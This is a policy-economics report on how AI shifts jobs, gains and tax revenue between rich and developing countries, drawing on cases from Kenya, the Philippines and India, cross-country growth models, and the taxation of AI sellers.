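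AI also makes it harder for new exporters to get started, because it takes over simple tasks first. Exporters usually begin with those tasks, as India did with routine coding, and move up as their workers gain experience. But many of the services that advocates recommend are hard to automate. Brookings includes tourism, transit trade and horticulture among Kenya's "industries without smokestacks", and all three rely on physical work, such as carrying freight to Uganda.

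Graduates have the most to lose. According to the World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have positioned themselves as regional hubs for service exports. Youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries in their region, and a large share of the unemployed young people are educated. The World Bank also lists Egypt among the countries where AI is more likely to raise employment linked to exports, because many of those jobs are in areas such as wholesale and retail trade, where AI can help workers without replacing them. Egypt could therefore gain jobs overall while its graduates lose the jobs they trained for.

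### What Kenya sells now

In 2022 Kenya adopted a ten-year plan to move its graduates into online outsourcing work. Some of this work is data labelling, in which workers outline objects in photographs, describe what happens in videos or judge a model's replies to give AI developers examples with the right answers attached. Sama, a San Francisco company, has done this work in Nairobi for Meta and OpenAI. It also has offices in Uganda, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

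Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. Sama told Citizen Digital (*Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*) that its staff receive living wages, full medical benefits and counselling. Both accounts may be accurate, since Sama employs only some of Kenya's labellers.

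Companies rarely publish what they pay for labelling. The best-known figures come from Time magazine, which reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama 12.50 dollars an hour for labelling harmful text. The workers took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, or 11 to 16 percent of the price, while a Filipino call agent on 30,000 pesos a month receives about 29 percent of the average revenue per worker. Sama said that the rest of the hourly rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Any profit went to Sama, an American company, and OpenAI kept the improved model.

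Demand looks weak in 2026. In April, Sama gave notice to 1,108 Nairobi workers after Meta, its largest client, ended a labelling contract. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* reports that Sama tried and failed to get an extension. AI probably did not replace these workers. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) notes that Meta left less than two months after the workers had told Swedish newspapers about the intimate footage they had to watch. The layoffs are better evidence of Kenya's dependence on a few foreign clients, any of which can leave within weeks.

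Kenya's trade in writing essays for students overseas has almost disappeared. Early this decade at least 40,000 people in Nairobi were paid to write them, according to researchers cited in The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*. Students can now get an essay from a chatbot, and the remaining work is mostly editing AI text to pass as human. Benjamin Ngugi, who had written essays for more than six years, told People Daily that jobs had become very hard to get without long-standing clients.

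The essay trade had at least 36 times as many workers as Sama laid off, and it is a clear case of AI's costs falling abroad. Most of the gain probably went to students, who now pay little or nothing, and only a little to AI companies. Universities may be no better off, because students still cheat by other means.

No one publishes a yearly count of Kenya's data labellers, so it is unclear whether their work is growing or shrinking. AI developers still need people to check their models, but the models can label simple images themselves, which leaves more work for doctors and programmers than for beginners. Kenya also hopes to use AI to sell more valuable services. *Remote Work 2.0* (allAfrica, 2026) suggests that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could help Kenyans sell software, accounting and customer support directly to foreign clients. This is still only a possibility, and Kenyans would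 be entering markets where Indian and Filipino firms already face pressure from AI.

### Advice, translation and local companies

The hopeful case depends more on using AI in the domestic economy. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Few of these businesses can afford an accountant or a marketing consultant, but many owners have a phone. According to IT-Online, UNCTAD found that small firms in developing countries already use AI for marketing, customer service and logistics, although many entrepreneurs did not understand which of their problems it could solve.

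Cheap AI has worked well in some public services, and a country can get these benefits without exporting anything. In a randomised trial in Ghana, an AI maths tutor called Rori raised pupils' scores by about as much as a year of schooling, at a running cost of around 5 dollars per pupil. In Kenya, more than three million people have enrolled in PROMPTS, which answers new and expectant mothers' questions by text. A trial in 40 health facilities found that women with access to it learned more and sought care more often.

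Machine translation could help exporters directly, for example by letting a Kenyan accountant who speaks no German write to clients in Munich. The trade economist Richard Baldwin has argued that good machine translation could let countries develop through services. The World Bank notes that digital services trade has grown quickly, but no one has shown that AI is the cause.

AI translation also opens the American market to Kenya's competitors. Sama's business in Nairobi relied partly on young workers who speak English, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* (2026). If AI translates well, a company can hire people who speak only Vietnamese or Portuguese, and English becomes less of an advantage. Translation is still weak inside Africa, because even the largest models perform much worse in African languages than in English or French.

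Local companies can sell AI products built on other people's models. The World Bank counted about 3,600 AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly three quarters adapt existing technology for other businesses, and fewer than 1 percent try to advance AI itself. Some of what these start-ups spend goes abroad, since Africa and Latin America together have about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

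Open models let some developers avoid paying a foreign AI lab. PROMPTS runs on UlizaLlama, a Swahili model that its developers adapted from Meta's Llama and run on their own server. This saves money only if enough people use the service, because the developers have to pay for hardware and skilled staff even if few people do.

### An AI adviser for small businesses

Between May and November 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested low-cost AI advice with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and other businesses. Half of them, chosen at random, could use WhatsApp to put business questions to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others received a business training guide. Eighty percent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

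The researchers found no measurable effect on average revenue and profit. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant. Those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger than the evidence that the successful owners gained.

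Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. But according to Columbia Business School, the weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones chose advice that suited their business. Price cuts can be expensive for a small shop. A hypothetical kiosk that buys bottles for 40 shillings and sells 100 a day at 50 shillings makes a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. If it cuts the price by 10 percent, it earns 5 shillings a bottle and has to sell 200 a day to make the same profit.

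Among call-centre agents with an AI assistant, by contrast, beginners gained most. A customer's billing question usually has a right answer, which the assistant can suggest, but a shop with falling sales may have any of a dozen problems, and the owner has to work out which advice applies. AI may therefore narrow the gap between workers doing the same well-defined job and widen the gap between businesses.

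The experiment measured a few months of self-reported sales and profits and tested a model that is now more than three years old. Assistants built on newer models may do better, especially if they ask about a shop's costs before suggesting a price cut. The one tested cost only a few dollars per person, so even a small average gain would have made it worthwhile.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a new trial under way in Kampala that gives entrepreneurs an AI mentor designed to help them understand their customers. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is also testing a voice chatbot with 1,200 small businesses in Tanzania. Voice could help owners who find it hard to read long text messages, but they would still have to judge the advice.

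### Adoption at home and abroad

In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five employees in the United States, India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About 20 percent of firms in the six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States.

| Share of firms using AI | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
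| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Chatbots, 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or process automation, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or process automation, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

The gap is widest among larger firms using AI agents or automating whole processes, the uses most likely to replace staff. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported about as much AI adoption as American firms, so the low average comes from the other four countries. The survey left out the very small and informal businesses where most people in poorer countries work.

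The gap is far larger among individual users. In April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries, which include Kenya, and 0.7 percent in the poorest countries. These estimates are based on web traffic and exclude other chatbots. Using a measure that covers more AI tools, Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South used AI in the second half of 2025, according to Brookings. This gap is much smaller, partly because the Global South includes many middle-income countries.

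Differences in jobs explain only part of the gap in AI use. Internet users in rich countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in the poorest countries, while the share of jobs exposed to AI was only about three times as high. Poor electricity and internet connections, low incomes and a lack of training also hold people back. Training can help, at least for promising companies. In a worldwide study of start-ups, those that learned how other firms had used AI successfully were 44 percent more likely to adopt it and almost doubled their revenue.

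Low adoption should also limit job losses. The World Bank reports a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries. Elsewhere the estimated fall was much smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The World Bank cautions that the data do not fully represent poorer countries, where employers fill many jobs without advertising online.

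An exporter can lose work even if no one in its own country uses AI, because its customers make the decision. Suppose a country has H office jobs serving customers at home and X serving customers abroad, and AI can do a share s of the work. If a share a of home employers and a share b of foreign customers switch to AI, and demand doesn't grow, the country loses

s × (a × H + b × X) jobs.

Suppose a country has 1,000 jobs serving home employers and 1,000 serving foreign customers, and AI can do 30 percent of the work in each group. If 5 percent of home employers and 50 percent of foreign customers use AI for that work, the country loses 15 jobs at home and 150 in exports. The savings from the lost export jobs go to the foreign customers and their AI suppliers. If home adoption also rose to 50 percent, the country would lose another 135 jobs, but its own firms would keep the savings, less what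 they paid for the AI.

Advertisements for office jobs fell mainly in rich countries, but on the freelance marketplace that Betai and Chen studied, contracts fell only for workers in developing countries. Essay writers in Nairobi lost their work because students abroad adopted ChatGPT. Slow adoption in Kenya protects a clerk who works for a Kenyan insurer, but it doesn't protect a freelancer whose clients are in London. It also delays the gains that might create other jobs for both.

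### Income from migrants

A country that exports few services can still be exposed to AI through the money its migrants send home. Tajikistan received 6.8 billion dollars in remittances in 2024, almost half of its GDP, so Murugan and colleagues raised its exposure score from 0.222 to 0.300. Russia, which sends 79 percent of the money, scores 0.298, and Germany, which sends some of the rest, scores 0.333.

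The score of 0.300 gives almost no weight to work inside Tajikistan. For every 100 dollars of GDP, the country receives about 48 from migrants, so an average that weighted both would be

(100 × 0.222 + 48 × 0.300) / 148 ≈ 0.25.

The method also assigns each migrant the host country's average exposure. Many Tajiks in Russia work in construction, and today's AI can do little of that work, so this overstates the risk to their jobs. AI could still affect them indirectly. If Russian office workers lost income, they would buy fewer new flats, and some might compete for manual jobs. If AI made Russia richer, there could be more building work.

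The Russian share is a World Bank estimate for 2021, which divides each country's remittances according to where its migrants live. On that share, a 10 percent fall in money from Russia would cost Tajik families the equivalent of 3.8 percent of GDP. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador depend similarly on money from the United States, where AI use is spreading much faster than in Russia. Their remittances are worth about a quarter of GDP and more than 80 percent come from the United States, so a 10 percent fall in that money would cost families at least 2 percent of GDP.

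## Estimates of how AI's gains divide among countries

The cases of the Philippines, India and Kenya count contracts, jobs and export earnings in one country at a time. Several teams of economists have instead estimated what AI could add to incomes in dozens of countries at once. Most of them start from a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ exposure × adoption × cost saved per task.

Adoption here means the share of firms that use AI for the exposed work, and the last term is the fraction of a task's cost that AI saves.

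In a hypothetical example, Arvenia is a rich country with many banks and software companies, and Belmora is a poor country where most people farm. AI cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent in both.

| | Exposure | Adoption | Cost saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.2% |
| Belmora | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45% |
| Belmora with Arvenia's adoption | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.8% |
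| Belmora with Arvenia's exposure | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.05% |

Arvenia gains more than nine times as much as Belmora, and differences in AI adoption explain most of the gap. Adoption is also easier to change than a country's mix of industries. Belmora could lay cables and train people within a few years, but shifting its economy from farming to banking would take longer.

The 4.2 percent is a saving in costs, so Arvenia becomes 4.2 percent richer only if the people and equipment that AI frees produce as much elsewhere. The formula therefore assumes that the transition costs nothing. It also assumes that countries don't trade, so under it the Philippines would gain whenever a Manila company adopted AI and lose nothing when the bank in Ohio did.

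### The OECD and Harvard model

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) accounts for trade by feeding the formula's results into a model of the world economy. The team works at Harvard and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries.

They assume that AI saves 30 percent per task in every country, the average of the three most precise results from experiments like the call-centre and coding trials. In the central scenario, a task counts as exposed if software built on a language model from 2023 could halve the time it takes. Just over 30 percent of tasks are exposed in the least exposed countries, and 60 percent in the most exposed.

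Adoption varies far more between countries. The team counts only firms that use AI in their core business, and finds an average of 4 percent across the OECD, with about 0.2 percent in Mexico and 7 percent in Ireland. They then assume that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, 23 percent of American firms used electricity, 40 percent used computers and the internet, and 60 percent of individuals used mobile phones. The central scenario assumes that AI spreads at the same pace as computers. By 2034, adoption is projected to reach 30 to 60 percent in leading countries such as Ireland, South Korea and the United States, depending on the scenario, and 2 to 10 percent in Mexico and Colombia.

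In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, or between 1 and 10 percent over ten years. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points if AI spreads slowly and 0.2 to 1.2 if it spreads quickly. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia are at the bottom. The formula roughly reproduces the 10 percent figure. If half of a country's tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 40 points, the gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percent. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for extra investment gives 9 percent.

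Differences in adoption also drive the gap between real countries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the countries at the bottom, instead of 0.1.

India's adoption figure is close to a guess. The team's statistical method, which predicts adoption from a country's infrastructure, skills and innovation, gives India a current rate of 0.04 percent. Less formal surveys suggest a rate 50 percent above the American one, or about 9.3 percent, which is more than 200 times as high. Most of the published results use the higher rate, which puts India and China among the biggest winners, with gains of 0.4 to 1 point a year. With the lower rate, India would gain very little from its own use of AI.

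### Cheaper imports and lost sales

In this model, trade changes a country's gain from AI in three ways. Its imports become cheaper when AI raises productivity abroad. Its exports gain or lose customers, depending on whether its firms adopt AI as fast as their competitors. Its firms may also learn to use AI from foreign suppliers that already use it.

Cheaper imports matter most to countries that adopt AI slowly. In the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members, these imports account for up to half of the total gain from AI.

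The team estimated what each country would gain if it alone adopted no AI. The median OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3 percent over a decade. Its imports would become cheaper, but its firms would lose sales at home and abroad to competitors whose costs had fallen.

In a hypothetical example, a country imports 100 dollars of software a month and exports 100 dollars of bookkeeping. AI abroad lowers the price of both by 10 percent. The country saves 10 dollars on software but has to charge 10 dollars less for bookkeeping or lose its customers, so it ends up no better off. If its export prices had stayed the same, it would have kept the saving.

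The lost sales are largest in countries that specialise in what AI does well. Finance, software and similar services make up about 40 percent of exports in the United Kingdom and Israel. If either country failed to adopt AI, it would lose about 0.2 points a year through reduced competitiveness, a quarter of its gain in the central scenario. These services are nearly 30 percent of India's exports, so India has much to lose too.

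There is little evidence that firms learn about AI from their suppliers. When the team assumes that firms learn about AI as quickly as inventors learn from foreign patents, the effect is small. In a second version, the effect is about six times stronger and Mexico's gain triples. But the team chose that strength so that adoption in its Latin American members would rise as much as in the European Union countries that benefit least from AI. The tripling results from this assumption, so it is not evidence that such learning happens.

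### Jobs and countries outside the model

The model holds employment constant, so everyone whose work AI takes over finds another job in the same country, and workers move freely between industries. Mexican and American factory workers did not adjust that smoothly. The estimates describe a country after the transition and leave out the cost of the transition.

The team also leaves out companies that use AI to bring work home from abroad, and gives customer service as an example. In the model, a bookkeeping exporter competes with foreign bookkeepers who use AI, and it can keep up by adopting AI itself. A Manila call centre can't always keep up that way, because its client can buy the AI system directly.

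The published results cover only the OECD and the G20. The team made rougher estimates for other countries to complete the world model but did not publish them, so there are no figures for the Philippines or Kenya. The model also leaves out the companies that sell AI. The team assumes that competition will pass the savings on to users, so the results don't count the profits of American labs, cloud companies and chip designers. Most of these omissions probably make the results look better than they should for countries that sell office work abroad.

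### Estimates from the IMF, the WTO and others

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model that includes low-income countries, but only as a group. It uses measures of preparedness (a country's digital infrastructure, skills and institutions) and of access to chips, data and AI technology in place of adoption.

By one set of estimates, AI raises world GDP by 1.3 to nearly 4 percent over a decade and American GDP by 1.9 to 5.6 percent. Advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, perhaps because governments restrict technology exports for security reasons, the effect on the United States is more than three times that on low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

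This gap is narrower than the tenfold one in the OECD and Harvard model partly because Cerutti and colleagues compare averages for large groups of countries, which hide the extremes. Preparedness probably also varies less between countries than projected adoption does.

In the IMF model, AI makes American schools, hospitals and other local services cheaper, which could lower the value of the dollar against poorer countries' currencies. A Filipino outsourcing firm would then receive fewer pesos for each dollar it earned. Losing service exports would weaken the peso, so the net effect on the exchange rate is unclear. The model also leaves out unemployment.

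The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, reaches a similar ranking of countries in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025). The paper combines how exposed 16 industries are to AI with how ready 56 economies are to adopt it. Emerging economies tend to gain less because they have fewer exposed industries and are less ready.

The World Trade Organization projects that by 2040 AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent and trade by nearly 40 percent, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025). The GDP gain equals about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2025, near the top of the OECD and Harvard range. Trade can grow without poorer countries exporting more. If a Philippine company pays an American lab for AI, world trade rises, but the income goes to the United States.

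| Estimate | Period | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues, central scenario | 10 years | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high growth | 10 years | 5.6% (United States) | Low-income countries gain about half as much as advanced economies |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low growth | 10 years | 1.9% (United States) | Not given separately |
| World Trade Organization | To 2040 | 12–13% (world) | Not given separately |

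The World Bank hopes AI could let poorer countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes about seven times larger in a century, but the countries at the bottom of the OECD and Harvard ranking would gain only about 7 percent in a decade, even with American levels of adoption. AI would have to do much more than the models assume to achieve what the World Bank hopes for.

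### Measuring how people use AI

Some researchers measure how much people already use AI rather than predict adoption. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) published the first scores in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, based on conversations from August 2025. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age person in India.

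In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that the gaps between countries had stayed the same between August and November 2025 and that a country's GDP per person largely explained its score. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the gaps had widened slightly by February 2026, when the 20 countries with the highest scores accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent. American states were meanwhile becoming more alike in their use.

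The index covers only one company's chat service, so a country where people prefer ChatGPT will score low however much AI it uses. Broader evidence shows a similar pattern, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 50 percent of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

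### The value of time saved

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, turn Anthropic's data into money. For each kind of task they calculate

value = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage.

Changes to existing software, for example, made up 4.3 percent of conversations. Fan and Nguyen assume 800 million conversations a week across all AI services, so about 34 million involved such changes. Claude estimated that such a task takes a person 3.5 hours alone and 0.3 hours with AI, a saving of 3.2 hours. At the American wage for that work, about 51 dollars an hour, the total time saved is worth 5.6 billion dollars a week, or 293 billion a year.

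They repeat this for every task in 86 countries, using each country's own wages, and estimate a total gain of 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 3.4 percent of the countries' combined GDP. The gain is 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. High-income countries receive 96 percent of the total. Low wages reduce the dollar value of an hour saved in Uganda, but they also reduce Uganda's GDP, so most of the gap in gains as a share of GDP comes from low AI use there.

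The total depends heavily on the estimate of 800 million conversations a week. Anthropic does not publish its user numbers, so Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users. They assume that half of them use Claude on any given day and hold three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They then get 800 million by assuming that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. Other plausible assumptions give totals from 1.6 to 6.1 trillion dollars. Claude's share of all chatbot web traffic is only 3 to 4 percent, and using that figure would make the total about seven times larger, close to a quarter of the 86 countries' GDP. Fan and Nguyen reject that share because Claude's users are unusually likely to be professionals.

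The value assigned to each conversation is also doubtful. Anthropic classed 42 percent of conversations in that week of February 2026 as personal and 12 percent as coursework, but Fan and Nguyen's method assigns an occupation to about 96 percent of the conversations it can classify. A student's homework question can therefore count as two and a half hours of a teacher's paid time. When Fan and Nguyen vary the hours saved within their statistical margins, the total stays between 2.5 and 2.9 trillion dollars. But those margins reflect the size of the sample and would not reveal a consistent error in Claude's judgement.

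The estimate also leaves out companies that connect Claude directly to their own software, which lowers it. Fan and Nguyen think this use could be worth another 1.1 trillion dollars a year from Anthropic's customers alone. But they do not subtract the cost of AI or any wages that displaced workers lose.

Anthropic's country data cover only its chat service, and the missing business use matters most for countries that sell office work. Appel and colleagues found that 77 percent of business use involved delegating tasks to Claude, compared with about half of chat use, and Anthropic reports that customer service is a common example. If a bank in Ohio replaces its customer service agents in Manila with a system built on Claude, neither the bank's saving nor the agents' loss appears in the data. If the bank's managers use the chat service to write their own reports, the time saved counts as an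 American gain.

### Gains within poor countries

Fan and Nguyen also ask which workers' tasks AI speeds up. They rank nine groups of occupations by pay and compare each group's share of the time saved with its share of workers. Their index is 0 if the two shares match and approaches 1 if nearly all the savings go to the best-paid occupations.

The United States scores 0.49, Kenya 0.78, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. In the United States, professionals are 23 percent of workers and account for 84 percent of the time saved, while the lowest-paid 65 percent account for 11 percent. In Kenya and India, nearly all the time saved comes from the work of managers and professionals, who are fewer than 10 percent of workers. This fits the finding by Appel and colleagues that coding made up over half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide.

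The scores for poor countries are probably too high. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds data on any task that too few people in a country use Claude for. In a country with few users, that removes most tasks and leaves only the most common ones, such as coding. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen followed over time, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group, probably more because of the missing data than because of how people there use Claude.

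The index also assigns each task to the occupation that usually does it, regardless of who asked for help. If a Kenyan kiosk owner asks Claude to plan a marketing campaign, the time saved counts towards a well-paid profession, even though the owner may be poor and may never have been able to hire a marketing consultant.

Even so, the savings are spreading. The index fell in 43 of the 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 23 in the three months before. It fell slightly faster in countries where English is an official language, such as India, Kenya and the Philippines. Fan and Nguyen think this is because laws, textbooks and business documents in English are well represented in AI training data.

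All of these measurements come from a small part of the market. The 18.9 million monthly users are less than 3 percent of the 700 million or more people who use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic does not operate in China. Anthropic (2026) added in June that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude now does much of its work in long tasks with little conversation. Comparisons between countries are more reliable than the dollar total because they do not depend on the guess about market size.

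### If AI can do most work

All these estimates assume AI much like that of the past few years. The OECD and Harvard model uses exposure figures for language models from 2023 and leaves out robots. But Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will speed up dramatically before 2030.

Suppose AI could do 90 percent of the work in both Arvenia and Belmora, including farm work, and saved 80 percent of the cost. With the same adoption as before, Arvenia's gain would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29 percent, and Belmora's would be about 7 percent. Arvenia would gain more only because of its higher adoption. Its gain would be four times Belmora's instead of nine times, but the difference between them would grow from about 4 percentage points to 22.

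At this scale, it is much harder to assume that displaced workers find equally productive jobs. An economy can probably find new work for 4 percent of its workers over a decade, but doing so for 29 percent would be much harder, especially if AI could also do most of the new jobs. If the displaced workers found no work at all, Arvenia would produce the same amount as before with fewer workers, and the gain would go to whoever owned the AI or bought its services.

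Countries that earn most of their income from labour could fare even worse. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, automation raises α, capital's share of income. Output per worker is (K/L)^α, where K/L is capital per worker, and the wage is (1 − α) × (K/L)^α. The table sets K/L at 10 for illustration.

| Capital's share, α | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 67% |
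| 0.60 | 3.98 | 1.59 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6.31 | 1.26 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 7.94 | 0.79 | 10% |

Wages rise at first and then fall. When capital's share reaches 0.9, world output is nearly four times its starting level, and the wage has fallen by 45 percent. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

More investment could reverse the fall in wages. At a capital share of 0.9, capital per worker would have to rise from 10 to about 19 to restore the original wage. But investment would not restore workers' share of income. The share of world income going to a country with 5 percent of the world's workers and no capital would fall from 3.3 to 0.5 percent, even if its people ended up better off.

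No country becomes poorer in the published results of the OECD and Harvard model, but the model could hardly show this kind of loss because it assumes AI makes labour and capital more productive together, so AI does not directly move income from workers to owners. The disagreement with Korinek and Stiglitz comes from that assumption, which the team's data do not test. Evidence on whether workers' share of income falls in the industries that adopt AI fastest would help settle the disagreement.

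The 2026 essay *What will AI do to global inequality* is less pessimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz because the poor region in its model has little educated labour for AI to replace. That is a reasonable description of a farming country, but if robots become able to do the farming cheaply, Korinek and Stiglitz's argument applies there too.

India and the Philippines fit the essay's model less well. Both are poorer per person than the United States, but they earn much of their foreign income by selling educated labour, and AI may lower the price of that labour long before robots can harvest rice.

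## Taxing AI income across borders

When a Manila call centre dismisses its agents, the Philippine government loses the income tax they paid. It usually has no right to make up the loss by taxing the profits of the foreign companies that sell AI to Filipinos.

### Why the seller's country taxes the profit

Most countries divide the right to tax foreign companies through bilateral treaties. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces these treaties to models that the League of Nations produced in 1928. Under the usual treaty, a company pays tax on its business profits only in the country where it is resident, unless it has a permanent establishment elsewhere, generally an office or other fixed place of business. The United Nations' *Workstream II Co-Leads’ Draft Issues Note* (2025), a paper for negotiators of a new tax treaty, dates these rules to the 1930s or 1940s, when it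 was hard to serve foreign customers without going to them. An AI company in California can now serve millions of people in the Philippines remotely.

Even a local office may earn little taxable profit, because it has to pay its parent company for the AI it sells. Tax law requires the parent to charge what an unrelated company would charge. Officials from developing countries told the negotiators that they often cannot find comparable deals to check the price against, and that the commercial databases are expensive or unsuitable.

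The treaties restrict some countries much more than others. Many developing countries have laws that tax any payment to a foreign supplier, wherever the supplier did the work, but their treaties often override those laws. *The UN Tax Convention Draft Protocol on Cross-Border Services*, from the tax research centre ICTD, calculates that treaties cover 76 percent of services imports in lower-middle-income countries, such as India and Kenya, but only 11 percent in low-income countries. The poorest countries are therefore the freest to tax AI imports, but they buy very little AI.

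### Taxes a buying country can use

Income tax treaties do not stop a country from charging value-added tax (VAT) on what its consumers buy. The government can require a foreign AI company to collect the tax from them and hand it over. The Philippines has charged its 12 percent VAT on foreign digital services since 2025. Businesses can usually reclaim VAT, so most of the revenue comes from households.

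A digital services tax takes a percentage of a large company's local revenue, whether or not the company makes a profit. France, Italy, Austria and Britain have one, and Poland plans a 3 percent tax, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026). Governments designed these taxes mainly for advertising, social media and online marketplaces, so they may not cover chatbot subscriptions.

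With a withholding tax, the customer deducts a percentage from each payment and sends it to its own government. The tax is easy to collect but can exceed the seller's whole profit. The United Nations model treaty has a lighter option for digital services. The customer's country multiplies the seller's local revenue by the seller's profit margin and applies its tax rate to 30 percent of the result.

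In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan, known as Pillar One, to let customers' countries tax part of large companies' profits. It would have applied to companies with revenue above 20 billion euros and a profit margin above 10 percent, and these countries could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin. VATupdate's *OECD Publishes Multilateral Treaty to Replace National Digital Services Taxes* (2023) put the profit reallocated to these countries at about 200 billion dollars and the extra tax at 17 to 32 billion, with low- and middle-income countries gaining most.

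Pillar One is effectively dead. Governments missed the June 2024 deadline for a final treaty, according to the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*, and the United States withdrew in 2025, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The OECD has since started a new dialogue. Finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich economies, expect a progress report by the end of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives*. EY reported in June 2026 that the US Treasury's Rebecca Burch insists countries should examine the evidence before deciding that existing rules are inadequate.

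Suppose a country buys $1 billion of AI services a year, a fifth of it for households, and taxes company profits at 25 percent. The table shows what each tax would raise if sales and pre-tax prices stayed the same.

| Tax | Seller with a 30% profit margin | Seller making a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12% VAT, paid only by households | $24m | $24m |
| 3% digital services tax that covers AI | $30m | $30m |
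| 10% withholding tax | $100m | $100m |
| UN model's option based on profit | $22.5m | 0 |
| Pillar One | $12.5m | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic meet Pillar One's revenue threshold, but they would owe nothing under it while they make losses. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, would owe tax. To collect tax from OpenAI and Anthropic now, a country has to tax their sales.

### American opposition

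On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, including countries with trade deals, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. A small exporting country could lose far more from such a tariff than the tax raises. If the country in the table sells 5 billion dollars of goods a year to Americans, a 0.6 percent fall in those sales would cost its exporters 30 million dollars, as much as its digital services tax raises. Turkey and Canada have already yielded to American pressure, according to Rzeczpospolita.

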